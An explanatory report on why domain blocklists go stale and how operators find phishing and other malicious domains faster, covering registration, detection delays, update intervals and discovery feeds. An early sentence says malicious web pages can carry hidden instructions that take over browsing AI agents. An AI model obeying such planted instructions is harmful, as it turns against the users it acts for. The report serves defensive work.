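# Keeping domain blocklists current against newly registered and fast-changing domains

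## What a domain blocklist is and why it goes out of date

A domain blocklist is a list of domain names that software refuses to open or warns about. Web browsers, mail systems, company firewalls and the servers that turn names into network addresses all check names against such lists, usually without the user noticing. Most lists target phishing (fake pages that collect passwords or card numbers), malware and spam. ICANN (2026), the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's naming system, calls them reputation block lists and says they contain data on malicious use, supplied by outside reputation providers.

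Developers of AI agents, programs that browse and act on a user's behalf, also restrict which sites those agents can open. A malicious page can contain hidden instructions that take over the agent, and some pages contain material the developer does not want the agent to fetch for any user.

Each blocklist entry records somebody's judgement of a domain name on a particular day. Domain names are cheap, and their owners can drop, move or sell them while the entry stays the same.

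### How a domain comes to exist and work

A person or company that wants a domain name such as example.com, called the registrant, leases it from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy or Namecheap. The lease often runs for a year at a time, and the name lapses if nobody renews it. The registrar passes the order to the registry, the organisation that runs all the names under one top-level domain, which is an ending such as .com, .org or .de. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of why criminals prefer some sellers to others, reports that there were 1,591 top-level domains in July 2024. Generic ones such as .com and .shop operate under contracts with ICANN, while country ones such as .de follow national rules.

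The registry then adds the name to its zone file, which lists the active domains under its ending and the name servers for each. Name servers are the machines that hold a site's current network address (its IP address). When someone opens example.com, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider, an employer or a public service. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it looks it up in three steps, which together take a fraction of a second. It queries a root server to find the machines that handle .com, then one of those machines to find the name servers for example.com, and then one of those name servers to get the address.

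The resolver keeps the answer for a period called the time-to-live, which the domain's operator sets and which can be a minute or a day. A short time-to-live lets the operator move a site to another machine almost at once, while a long one means that some users get changes late, including blocks applied upstream of the resolver.

Registrars and registries also keep a registration record for each domain, with its creation and expiry dates, registrar, name servers and status. People used to read these records through WHOIS, a plain-text lookup service. Its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), returns them in a structured form that software can process. Privacy rules now hide most registrants' names. Two other records help outsiders notice a domain. Passive DNS is a record of lookups seen on real networks. It shows when a name first came into use and where it pointed, but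 has no data on names that nobody has looked up. A certificate transparency log is a public record of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. Because nearly every site uses one, a new name often appears in the log before anyone visits the site.

### One domain from purchase to abandonment

Suppose that on 1 March a fraudster buys parcel-fee.example and thirty-nine similar names for under a dollar each. (The name is invented, and the ending .example is reserved for illustrations.) The registry activates it within minutes. Outsiders typically receive copies of zone files once a day, so for some hours a list operator who relies on them cannot know that the name exists.

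That afternoon the fraudster obtains a certificate, and the name appears in a public log. A blocklist operator can now see the name but has nothing to judge, because the site stays empty for six weeks. The fraudster is waiting on purpose, because security systems distrust new names. *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026), a study of domain sales by the consultancy Interisle, describes criminals who leave domains unused for months for this reason. A list that blocks every name for its first day, or even its first month, will have stopped blocking this one before it does any harm.

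On 12 April, text messages go out demanding a delivery fee, and the first victims enter their card numbers. Some hours later, the list operator receives a report, looks at the page and adds the domain to the blocklist. The detection delay is a few hours if measured from first harmful use, but six weeks if measured from registration. Published figures use both starting points, which are easy to confuse.

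The listing does not yet protect everyone. Each enforcement point, meaning the software that checks an address against the list, works from its own copy and keeps allowing the page until its next refresh. Where a resolver does the blocking, devices that looked the name up earlier may keep the old answer until its time-to-live runs out. By evening the fraudster notices that traffic has dropped and puts the same page on the second of the forty names, only the first of which is on the list.

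A week later the registrar suspends parcel-fee.example. The fraudster still holds the registration, but the name is no longer in the zone file, so the blocklist entry blocks nothing. Nobody renews the registration the next March, and the registry deletes the name after a grace period of some weeks. A real courier firm buys it in June. If nobody has removed the entry by then, the list blocks the firm's domain.

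### The kinds of change that make a list stale

Newly registered domains do their damage in the first hours. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026), a half-yearly count from one of the best-known list operators, explains that if a criminal buys a domain and uses it immediately, security staff have almost no chance of having seen it before. Speed matters less for sites with long-lived technical content. These sites gain readers through links and search engines over months or years, so a delay of hours probably does little harm, unless somebody copies a known site to a new domain.

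Malicious domains are often registered in bulk, so a blocklist that misses one can miss hundreds. Rose and Aaron call a set of domains bulk-registered if all of them were blocklisted and at least ten were registered through the same registrar with no more than ten minutes between one registration and the next. By that test, 7.3 million of 8.3 million listed domains from 2025, or 88%, were registered in bulk. The largest set held 10,848 names, all registered through one registrar in a little over five hours. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reports that ICANN's researchers, using only public data, found at least one related domain for 56.4% of the malicious registrations in their sample. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases a malicious domain is usually part of a larger purchase.

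Lists often catch only part of such a purchase. Rose and Aaron show fourteen numbered names from one sequence, all ending in .pink, which they link to Funnull, a hosting network for fraud sites that the US government sanctioned in May 2025. Blocklist operators or the FBI had identified seven of the names but missed the other seven, which differed by only a few digits. Names like these come from a domain generation algorithm, a program that produces names by rule and can keep producing more.

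Price explains much of this. Nosyk and colleagues compared registrars and domain endings and found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains. The number was 401% higher where a registrar let customers register names or open accounts through software. These are associations, not experimental results, but they fit the way these buyers treat domain names as disposable. Someone who maintains a technical archive has more reason to keep an address that readers know, so the finding about bulk buying is the least likely to apply to such sites.

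A blocklist of names still works when a site changes machines, because the name stays the same. But the supporting evidence goes stale, such as an operator's inference that a new domain is bad because it shares a server with known bad ones. Rose and Aaron found that some of Funnull's .pink domains switched to other name servers a few days after they were created. Fast flux, the rapid rotation of addresses behind one name, is an extreme form of this. A list fails outright when the owner moves the content to a new name, which technical sites can do as easily as any other.

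Compromised sites make it harder to decide what to list. If an intruder adds a harmful page to a legitimate website, the owner may remove it within days, and the entry then blocks an innocent site. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 1.1 million domains reached blocklists in a year, of which criminals had registered 725,000. The remaining third or so includes break-ins and the abuse of free hosting services. A free host may put thousands of unrelated customers under one registered domain, and an entry for the whole domain blocks all of them. University servers, code repositories and document archives have the same structure, so the same problem applies to technical content.

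Expired names can make a list wrong in two ways. A harmless buyer can take over a listed name, as the courier firm did, and a harmful buyer can take over a name with a good record and inherit its trust. Rose and Aaron put the 2025 renewal rate at 67% for all generic domains and about 75% for .com and .net. For .bond, which bulk buyers have favoured, it was 0.5%. These rates show how many names lapse each year, but not how many are bought again. Old technical sites also lapse when their owners lose interest or die. A list meant to keep entries for years will be affected by more of these changes than a phishing list that drops its entries quickly.

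### How many names there are to judge

Spamhaus treats a domain as new if it has just been registered or has just appeared in traffic for the first time. It gathers these names from passive DNS, mail data and the zone files that registries share, and says it counts only the domains it can see. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2025) reports 43.5 million new domains for April to September 2025. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) reports 57.1 million for the same months of 2026, or about 312,000 a day.

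| Who counted | Period | New domains | Listed as malicious or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | April to September 2025 | 43.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Spamhaus | October 2025 to March 2026 | 46.9 million | 2.15 million |
| Spamhaus | April to September 2026 | 57.1 million | 3.37 million |
| Rose and Aaron (generic endings only) | Registered in 2025, listed by 18 May 2026 | 85.0 million | 8.5 million |

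In the Spamhaus rows, the listings in the last column can include domains registered before that half-year, so they are not a share of the new domains in the column before it. Between the first two periods, new domains rose by 7.6% while listings fell by a third. Listings also vary widely by month, from fewer than 200,000 in the quietest month of the winter half-year to 650,000 in March 2026 and 1.15 million in September 2026, the highest monthly total Spamhaus has on record. A team staffed for the average month will be short of people when a large campaign begins.

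Even a broad source like Spamhaus seems to miss roughly a fifth of new domains with generic endings. About three quarters of the new domains it sees have such endings, or about 68 million from April 2025 to March 2026, while Rose and Aaron counted 85 million in calendar year 2025. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap by only nine months.

Rose and Aaron also estimated how many of the 85 million domains went to criminals. Blocklists already included 8.5 million, or 10%, and they judged that about 98% of those were bought for abuse rather than broken into later. They added two percentage points for domains that would be listed by the end of 2026, because 2.3 million domains from 2024 weren't listed until 2025. This brought the estimate to 10.1 million. An ICANN study of registration batches had found two unlisted related domains for every three listed ones, and applying that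 ratio raised the estimate to 16.8 million, or 20%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step. When Rose and Aaron searched for unlisted relatives under three domain endings, they found between 38% and 63% more domains, somewhat below the two thirds that they applied to the whole market. But only 56.6% of the 332,000 Funnull domains that the FBI published ever reached the blocklists Rose and Aaron monitored, which implies 77% more domains than were listed. Replacing the ICANN ratio with 38% and 77% gives a range of roughly 16% to 21%, so 20% is a reasonable guess, towards the upper end.

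### ICANN's objection

ICANN does not accept a blocklisting as proof of abuse. CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* summarises an August 2026 post in which three members of ICANN's technology office argued that any estimate of malicious registrations depends on how one defines abuse, what evidence one requires and how one counts. ICANN's contracts define abuse narrowly, as botnets (networks of hijacked computers), malware, phishing, pharming (redirecting users to fake sites) and spam that delivers one of these, so the definition does not cover fraud in general. WhoAPI's *The Trouble With Counting Malicious Domains* reports another point from the same post, that even good evidence that a domain was used for abuse does not establish why someone registered it.

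The number of listings found also depends on the choice of lists. ICANN pointed out in 2025 that volunteer-run lists miss whatever their contributors fail to notice, while commercial ones depend on which networks their customers run. According to the trade newsletter Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*, ICANN's own researchers started from young generic domains on a selection of lists in late September 2025 and found about 4,000 new listings a day. Rose and Aaron's total works out at about 23,000 a day for 2025, but the two groups did not count the same thing.

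Nosyk and colleagues applied a strict standard to 108,000 registered domains from three phishing lists. They kept only those that were under 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry took down within a month, which left about 28,000. That test surely discards many maliciously registered domains, since registrars often fail to act. Of the .loan domains that Rose and Aaron found on blocklists, only 7% left the zone file before their first anniversary. Nosyk and colleagues also started from domains of every age, whereas Rose and Aaron looked only at names registered in a single year, which excludes old sites that were hacked.

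An industry critique, CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, objects that Interisle also counted listings that the list operators do not tie to a specific kind of abuse. Interisle replies in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that its tables mark where they count only malicious registrations, and that studies with different data and methods keep finding the same problems.

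ICANN's objection is strong against using blocklists to penalise a registrar or take a name away from its owner. It is weaker against using them for protection, because refusing to open a page is a smaller and more easily reversed step than deleting a domain. The dispute over the malicious share hardly matters for a list of weapons-relevant sources, since neither side was counting technical content. The number of new names, some 300,000 a day, is still relevant because any new copy of a listed site would have to be found among them.

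## Setting how fast the list must be updated

Users of a domain blocklist stay exposed to a harmful site until somebody notices it, somebody checks the report and adds an entry, and the enforcement point next refreshes its list. The update interval affects only the last of these delays. An enforcement point that refreshes once a day applies a new entry twelve hours late on average.

### How long each delay lasts

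*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) has the most complete breakdown, though it is several years old. It used logs from a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many fake pages load logos and other files from the real company's servers, so the company's logs record when people visit those pages. In the year from October 2018, they recorded 4.8 million visits that the team could tie to the company's customers.

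Anti-phishing organisations detected the average campaign nearly nine hours after its first victim arrived, by which time 63% of the victims had already visited. The last victim came about twelve hours after detection, 21 hours after the first. Browser warnings took another seven hours after detection to reach their full effect. They cut the attacks' success to 72% of its earlier level after one hour and to 44% after two. Oest and colleagues point out that a warning can be late because the list operator has not flagged the page yet or because the browser has not received the new entry, and their seven-hour figure includes both delays.

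*PhishTime*, another study from 2020, eliminated the wait for discovery by creating 2,862 fake PayPal pages and reporting them to blocklist operators. The lists took as little as 55 minutes on average to respond to simple pages. Common evasive measures, even a shortened link that redirected to the page, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes.

So for email phishing at that time, detecting an attack took several times as long as acting on a report. Both studies concern imitations of a single brand, and *Sunrise to Sunset* includes only pages that loaded the company's files, which accounted for about 39% of the known phishing hosts targeting it. These times may well be different now. Later studies cover far more brands, but they seldom include data on victims, and most measure time from registration.

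### From registration to removal

The largest of these later studies, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), followed 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. Most came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports from banks, internet providers and security firms. The team found registration dates for 76% of the domains by combining registration records, zone files, certificate logs and passive DNS.

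Lim and colleagues classed 66.1% of the domains as maliciously registered. They put a domain in this group if it contained a brand name, misspelt one, contained no English word, or was registered together with similar names. They treated the rest as compromised. The median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains and 86 days for compromised ones. The means were much longer, at 206 and 332 days, because a minority of the domains were years old.

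Both medians count from registration, so they include any idle weeks before an attack and don't measure how quickly defenders react. For a compromised site, the count also includes all the time the site was legitimate before the break-in. The median was 440 days for domains used to imitate Microsoft and 1.4 days for those used to imitate the US Postal Service (USPS). Nearly half of the Microsoft group counted as compromised, compared with a tenth of the USPS group. Much of the gap between these two medians probably reflects the age of the sites that criminals broke into.

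The split is also rough. Half of the supposedly compromised domains were under three months old at detection, which is young for an established site. Nosyk and colleagues used an age under 90 days as one sign of a malicious registration. Many of these domains were probably bought for phishing under names that passed none of the four tests. The test for English words must also wrongly flag some honest sites with foreign names.

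Other estimates of the share of phishing domains that were registered maliciously vary widely. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) puts it at about three quarters in recent years, but *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale* (Moura, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of phishing domains under the Dutch, Irish and Belgian country domains were compromised. An operator whose users mostly visit sites under such country domains should therefore expect less from any method that relies on a domain being new.

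Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains remained reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection, measured to the day the name disappeared from its zone file. Domains with misspelt brand names lasted 23 days and those with correctly spelt ones 19.9. Registry rules account for some of the variation. Moura and colleagues report that the Dutch registry suspends a phishing domain after 66 hours and the Irish one after 30 days, while the Belgian registry acts as soon as it can. A blocklist is most useful between detection and removal, because defenders know about the domain but the registrar or registry has not yet acted.

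Lim and colleagues also compared blocklists and found that domains appeared on four public lists a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days after APWG reported them. The median was 64 days for a fifth list, Phishing.Database, and 931 days for a sixth, Phishunt. The longest gaps are hard to trust because the team collected APWG's data from July 2021 but the other lists' data only from the end of May 2024. A domain that APWG reported in 2021 could therefore not appear elsewhere in the data until almost three years later. The lags of two to four days are more believable, and they matter to anyone who builds a blocklist from other lists.

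There are no comparable figures for sites with long-lived technical content, because nobody has measured how long they exist before a list operator notices them. The registration date would be a poor starting point for that measurement, since a site can run for years before anyone posts something hazardous on it.

### Why published lifetimes run from minutes to months

In the DNS Research Federation's post *Phishing attacks*, which uses data from about 2022, phishing domains were on average 21 days old when they first appeared on OpenPhish, a public phishing list. This figure is given as the average lifetime of a phishing domain, but it excludes any time the domains stayed online afterwards. Most were listed much sooner than the average: 39% within a day of registration and 63% within four days, while the rest took up to 179 days.

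*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) found that domains had a median age of 60 days when first detected, but its sample included malware and other abuse.

After detection, individual phishing pages last a much shorter time than domains. For *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) visited 286,237 phishing addresses from APWG's feed every 30 minutes and recorded when each stopped responding. Pages lasted a mean of 54 hours after appearing in the feed, and a median of 5.5 hours. Lim and colleagues, using the same feed, got 11.5 days because they measured until the domain name stopped resolving. In a sample of dead pages imitating the ten most targeted brands, Lee and colleagues found that 67% had gone because the domain name no longer resolved. Another 27% had gone although the server still answered, so the domain still worked and could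 host another page.

Reported lifetimes range from minutes to months. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam text messages that phone users had forwarded to a reporting number, gives a median lifetime of 118 days for 5,854 domains. Google (2024) stated that most unsafe sites exist for less than 10 minutes, and gave this as its reason for having Chrome check addresses in real time against a list on Google's servers. Google's announcement does not explain how it counts sites or when it starts measuring their lifetimes.

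| Source | What was timed | From | Until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Maliciously registered domains | Registration | Detection | Median 16.3 days |
| DNSRF | Domains | Registration | Listing by OpenPhish | Average 21 days |
| Lim and colleagues | Domains | Detection | Removal from zone file | Average 11.5 days |
| Lee and colleagues | Pages | Report in APWG's feed | Page stops responding | Average 54 hours, median 5.5 hours |
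| Oest and colleagues | Campaigns against one brand | First victim | Last victim | Average 21 hours |
| Google | "Sites" | Not stated | Not stated | Most under 10 minutes |

These results can all be true at once. Suppose a fraudster buys a domain on 1 June, leaves it idle until 20 June, then creates a new page address for each batch of text messages and deletes each page after ten minutes. A blocklist operator finds the domain on 21 June, and the registry suspends it on 10 July. The domain was 20 days old when it was listed and stayed reachable for another 19 days, but no page lasted longer than ten minutes. Lee and colleagues would have missed most of these pages, because their crawler could record a page only if it reached APWG's feed and was still up when the crawler arrived.

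The relevant lifetime for a domain blocklist is the period in which a domain does harm, because one entry blocks every later page on that domain. Google's ten-minute figure matters more for lists of individual page addresses. It applies to a domain blocklist only where criminals abandon the domain along with the page.

### How much exposure a given update interval covers

A simple model shows how the update interval and the detection delay combine. Suppose visitors arrive at a steady rate while a site is online, and site lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean L. A site that has been online for a month is then as likely to go offline in the next hour as a site on its first day. The chance that a site is still online at time t after launch is e^(-t/L).

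Adding up that chance over all times gives L, the average time online. Adding it up only from time D onwards gives L × e^(-D/L), the average time online after a delay of D. A list that starts to block a site after a delay D therefore covers this share of the visits:

coverage = e^(-D/L)

Now suppose that detection and listing take no time at all, but that the enforcement point fetches the list only once every T. A site can appear at any moment between two refreshes, so its wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. Averaging e^(-D/L) over those waits gives:

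coverage = (L/T) × (1 − e^(-T/L))

If detection takes a fixed time D and the refresh wait is added to it, coverage is the product of the two expressions.

| Average time online (L) | Detection delay (D) | Refresh every (T) | Visits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 30 minutes | 32% |
| 10 minutes | None | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 54 hours | None | 1 hour | 99% |
| 54 hours | None | 1 day | 81% |
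| 21 days | None | 1 day | 98% |
| 21 days | None | 1 week | 85% |
| 21 days | 16.3 days | 1 hour | 46% |
| 21 days | 16.3 days | 1 day | 45% |
| 21 days | 16.3 days | 1 week | 39% |

The ten-minute rows treat Google's figure as a mean, following *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, which applies it to the average malicious site. Chrome used to refresh its stored list every 30 to 60 minutes, so under this model it could have covered at most a third of the visits to such sites, even if Google had detected every site instantly. Checking a central list at each visit removes the refresh wait, but detection still has to be very fast. With a response time of 55 minutes, the shortest average in *PhishTime*, a list would cover less than 1% of the visits to sites that last ten minutes on average, even if browsers received each new entry immediately.

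When sites last three weeks on average and detection is slow, the update interval has little effect on coverage. Going from daily to hourly refreshes raises coverage by one percentage point. Halving the detection delay to about eight days, with daily refreshes, raises it by 21 points, to 66%. Copying entries from a list that runs four days behind the best source lowers coverage by about eight points, several times what an operator could gain by refreshing hourly.

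### How far to trust these percentages

The inputs come from different datasets, and two of them do not measure exactly what the model needs. The 21 days are DNSRF's age at listing, used as a stand-in for time online because no study in the table gives the time from a domain's first harmful use to its end. The 16.3 days are a median counted from registration rather than from first harm. DNSRF also measured from the first recorded DNS lookup and got an average of 16 days, but the first lookup is hardly a better marker of first harm, since 85% of its domains had lookups within a day of registration, probably because sellers set up new names automatically. The true delay from first harm to listing is probably shorter, and the 46% illustrates the proportions rather than estimating what any real list achieves.

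The assumption that page lifetimes are exponential is wrong, and it makes slow lists look worse than they are. The pages that Lee and colleagues followed had a mean lifetime of 54 hours. Exponential lifetimes with that mean would have a median of 37 hours, but the actual median was 5.5. Many pages go offline almost at once, while a few last for weeks and account for most of the time online. Google's Safe Browsing list took an average of 109 hours to detect a page. At that age, 16% of the pages were still up, and they lasted another 173 hours on average. Roughly half of all the hours that pages spent online therefore came after the 109-hour mark, compared with the 13% that the exponential formula gives.

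The assumption that visits arrive steadily is equally doubtful, and it makes slow lists look more effective than they are. In the campaigns that Oest and colleagues timed, detection came about 41% of the way through, so steady traffic would have left 59% of the victims still to come. Only about 37% came later. Fraudsters send their messages in bursts, and people tend to click soon after a message arrives. The two errors partly offset each other, but they won't necessarily cancel out for a particular list.

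The model also gives every site the same traffic. Oest and colleagues found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and that some of these attacks stayed online for months. The largest, by number of identified customers, ran for 259 days on a compromised domain. A list that catches this attack early but misses thousands of tiny sites protects more people than the share of domains it lists would suggest.

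### Choosing an interval

When the refresh interval T is short compared with the average lifetime L, the share of visits missed because of the delay between refreshes is close to T/(2L). To miss no more than about 5% this way, an operator needs to refresh ten times within an average lifetime. That means refreshing about every two days for domains that last 21 days, every five hours for pages that last 54 hours, and every minute for sites that last ten minutes. At one-minute intervals, querying a central list at each visit makes more sense than sending out copies.

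Detection delay also limits the benefit of frequent updates. If an operator typically needs two weeks to find a domain, a daily refresh adds half a day on average, and an hourly one would save most of that. Money spent on better reporting or an earlier data source would usually reduce the total delay more.

Averages can mislead here, though, because a list catches some domains sooner than others. DNSRF's figures suggest that nearly four in ten reach a list within a day of registration, and for those the wait for the next refresh can be the longest remaining delay. The clearest case is fake delivery pages. Lee and colleagues found that half of the pages imitating USPS were gone within 1.8 hours of being reported, so an entry that reaches users the next morning comes too late for most of them. An operator who covers this kind of fraud should base the update schedule on the list's fastest detections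 and send out new entries within minutes. A sensible compromise is to send small additions often and the complete list once a day.

By the same formulas, the list can be updated much less often for long-lived technical content. Suppose, for illustration, that a site with hazardous technical material stays up for two years on average. The list then misses about half a percent of visits if it is updated weekly and about 2% if it is updated monthly. If detection takes six months, it misses 22%. Steady traffic is also a more natural assumption for reference material than for a phishing page that depends on one burst of messages.

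Two things could justify a faster pace. First, somebody may copy a listed site to a new name. If the operator learns of the copy the same day, there is little reason for enforcement points to wait a week for the entry. Second, the model gives every visit equal weight. This is reasonable for phishing, where blocking 98% of visits prevents roughly 98% of the losses. With material that could help someone build a weapon, a single successful visit may be enough, so the few visits that get through between refreshes matter more than their share of the total. Refreshing a short list daily takes few resources and removes most of that gap, but nearly all of the exposure would still occur in the months before anyone finds the site.

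## Finding new domains before they are reported

An operator who relies on reports learns of a harmful site only after somebody has visited it. Operators can instead watch for new domain names as they appear. Several data sources make this possible, but most show only that a name exists, so the operator still has to decide which of some 300,000 new names a day to investigate.

### Zone files arrive once a day

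Registries of generic top-level domains share their zone files through ICANN's Centralized Zone Data Service, which provides one snapshot of each file per day. An operator can compare today's snapshot with yesterday's to find nearly every name the registry has added, including names that nobody has visited yet. New names can take up to a day to appear, or longer when a registry publishes late. The comparison misses any name that is added and removed between two snapshots.

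Live zones change much more often than once a day. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024), a study of the names that daily snapshots miss, found that the .com and .net registries update their zones about once a minute and other generic registries every 15 to 30 minutes. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, once offered subscribers a feed of changes every five minutes. It ended the service over concerns about spammers, because attackers had exploited the short time between a name appearing in the feed and its owner first taking steps to protect it.

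### Certificate logs show many names within the hour

Sommese and colleagues used certificate logs to measure how many domains the snapshots miss. From 1 November 2023 to 31 January 2024, they extracted the domain names from each newly logged certificate and dropped any name already in the latest snapshot. They checked the registration records to see when each remaining name was created. For the first 48 hours, they also sent DNS queries about each name every ten minutes. Some of these queries went directly to the registry's servers, which showed when a name left the zone. They called a domain transient if it never appeared in any snapshot, allowing three days for late files.

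This method found 6.8 million names before they appeared in the zone files, or 42% of the 16.3 million new names in those files over the three months. It found half of them within 45 minutes of registration and about 30% within 15 minutes. The other 58% did not get a certificate straight away, so they appeared in the zone files first. The share found early was highest for .bond, at 83%, so the method may work best on some of the endings that bulk buyers favour.

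Certificate logs also produce false discoveries. A certificate issuer may reuse an earlier check of domain control for up to 398 days, so it can issue a certificate for a name that has since lapsed. One study first counted 68,042 transient domains, about 1% of the names it had found. It could not get registration records for a third of these, and nearly all of that third had existed earlier. Removing that third and some misdated names left 42,358 confirmed cases, more than half of which had disappeared within six hours.

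The true number is larger. The Dutch registry, which records every .nl registration, counted 334 domains that were registered and removed between snapshots in the same months. The certificate method found 99 of them, or 30%. If it found the same share on generic endings, those endings had about 140,000 transient domains, a little under 1% of new registrations, though this is a rough extrapolation from one small country ending.

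Two large registrars said they remove names this early almost always because of abuse, account suspensions or card fraud. Ten blocklists flagged only 5% of the confirmed transient domains, and 94% of those listings came after the domain was removed. These misses and delays are less serious because registrars had already taken the domains out of service.

Some risk remains after a domain is deleted, since resolvers may keep an old answer for up to a day. *Lost in Transit*, a 2025 talk by Sommese, describes a blocklist that adds about 700 deleted names a day, refreshes every minute and drops each entry after 24 hours. Quad9, a public resolver, applied it in April and May 2025. Of some 42,000 blocked domains, 78% received at least one query, though most received fewer than ten. A query does not always mean a visit, and for some of the busiest names, many queries seem to have come from mail servers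 checking a sender's identity. Names that live for a few hours hardly matter for a list of technical sources.

### What passive DNS, registration records and reports add

Passive DNS does not depend on certificates, so it can reveal names that certificate logs miss. Sommese and colleagues compared their own data for 9 May 2024 with a commercial feed from DomainTools that relies on passive DNS. The commercial feed had about 5% more new domains, but the two overlapped by only about 60%, so an operator with just one of them would miss a fifth or more of the domains in the two combined. For transient domains, the overlap was 33%.

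Registration records are of little use for finding new domains, because an outsider has to know a name before looking it up. Registries also limit the rate of lookups. DarkDNS reports making about 76,000 lookups a day, never more than one per second. The records are still the best way to learn when a domain found elsewhere was registered, and they identify the registrar, which helps when searching for related domains.

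The nine-hour average delay that Oest and colleagues measured suggests that user reports are slow. But users can report what they saw on a page, whether the site is new or ten years old. Feeds of new domain names cannot reveal a hacked site or a harmful document on an established domain.

Checking a domain only on its first day reveals little, even if the domain is malicious. Mashood and Nabeel found that 7.4% of malicious domains had reached VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted addresses through many security scanners, within a day of registration, 29.9% within a week, and 90% within 403 days. An operator who watches new registrations therefore needs to keep the names and recheck them for about a year.

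### Country-code endings

Most country registries do not take part in ICANN's zone file service, so outsiders have no daily file to compare. Certificate logs can partly replace it. In earlier work, Sommese and two co-authors used these logs to find more than half of the domains under several country endings for which they also had the full zone file.

The missing part probably includes many obscure sites. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) searched Netlas, a commercial index, for certificates for Danish domains. They found them for 88% of popular domains but only 43% of little-visited ones and 35% of 762 phishing domains. Netlas is itself incomplete, so the true shares are likely to be higher. The phishing domains also looked much like ordinary little-visited ones, and no single feature of a certificate or name separated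 them reliably. Someone watching only public data could easily miss a small technical site under a country-code ending. An operator particularly interested in one country would do better to ask that country's registry for access, as the DarkDNS team did in the Netherlands.

### Efforts to get faster data

Sommese and colleagues proposed that registries bring back rapid zone updates for approved subscribers, such as security researchers, network operators and police. They also published their own stream of new names. Sommese's *Data Needs and Feeds for Fighting DNS Abuse* describes how that stream has grown into a set of live feeds that include repeated DNS measurements. The feeds are free for non-profit use but come with no guarantee of service. The paper also suggests that registries record every zone change in a public log, much as issuers already do with certificates.

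In 2025 Sommese and a colleague proposed a working group on rapid updates within ICANN's security advisory committee. The publication list on ICANN's *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC)* page includes no report on the subject up to 23 November 2026. In a June 2026 briefing, GAC, the committee through which governments advise ICANN, still listed real-time detection of short-lived abuse among the problems ICANN has not prioritised for immediate policy work. Outsiders can now get a good free feed from certificate logs, but ICANN's zone file service still updates daily.

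### From one bad domain to its siblings

Criminals tend to buy domains in batches, so one known bad domain can lead to others. Felegyhazi, Kreibich and Paxson (2010), in *On the Potential of Proactive Domain Blacklisting*, started from 3,653 .com domains that a spam blocklist had added in January 2010. They used zone files to find each domain's name servers, and kept only those that served their own domain or whose domain was less than a year old. This excluded the big hosting companies, whose name servers also handle many legitimate sites.

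Next, Felegyhazi and colleagues collected all the domains that had switched to the same name server at the same time, and kept those that shared a registrar and registration date with a known bad domain. This produced 12,799 domains. Outside sources later rated 93% of them suspect, and nearly 73% eventually reached a blocklist, a median of about two days after the method found them. The researchers counted the 7% not rated suspect as errors, although the ones they checked by hand often looked malicious too.

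Hosting can also supply the link. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors hosting infrastructure with a poor reputation and judges the domains there without examining their pages. The system found about 19,000 new malicious domains a day, days to weeks before popular blocklists did. In tests it caught 86.9% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, and 99.7% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about a quarter of the test domains were malicious. If only one domain in a hundred were malicious, the same error rates would make about one flag in ten wrong.

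Registrars are better placed than outsiders to find related domains because they know which customer account bought each name. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a draft from ICANN's policy body for generic endings, would require a registrar that has good evidence against one domain to check related domains it manages. It suggests looking for shared accounts, naming patterns and name servers, but warns that resellers and privacy services can make unrelated customers look connected. Registrars would not have to check with each other, so if a campaign used several registrars, each would need its own evidence before it had to check for related domains. The draft uses ICANN's narrow definition of abuse and would not cover hazardous technical content.

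### PhishLumos, a current example

*PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) automates this kind of investigation with a large language model. The system starts from a single phishing address and retrieves past scans of the page, along with the history of its domain, server addresses and certificates. For 77% of the addresses in the test, scanners received an error, a redirect or an ambiguous response instead of the phishing page. In such cases the system searches for other sites with the same servers, certificates or registration patterns. It then drafts seven to ten search rules, tries each on a small sample and keeps the best. Mail filters and web proxies can apply these rules without running the language model.

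The test covered 103 campaigns, with 6,020 addresses verified between January 2023 and March 2025 by analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national incident response team. In the median campaign, the rules matched every known address. They also matched 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, and 80.5% of these were later flagged by at least one of the about 90 security engines on VirusTotal.

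That leaves about 15,000 addresses that no engine flagged. Chiba and colleagues take them as a sign of how well the phishing pages evade scanners, but some may be innocent sites. The paper's error checks don't rule this out. The rules matched no top-ranking websites, and a separate test on 1,000 safe addresses, including corporate and popular sites, gave an error rate of 0.1%. But an overly broad rule would first match small sites that share a server with a phishing page, and neither check was designed to find those. A flag from one engine in 90 is also fairly weak evidence of phishing.

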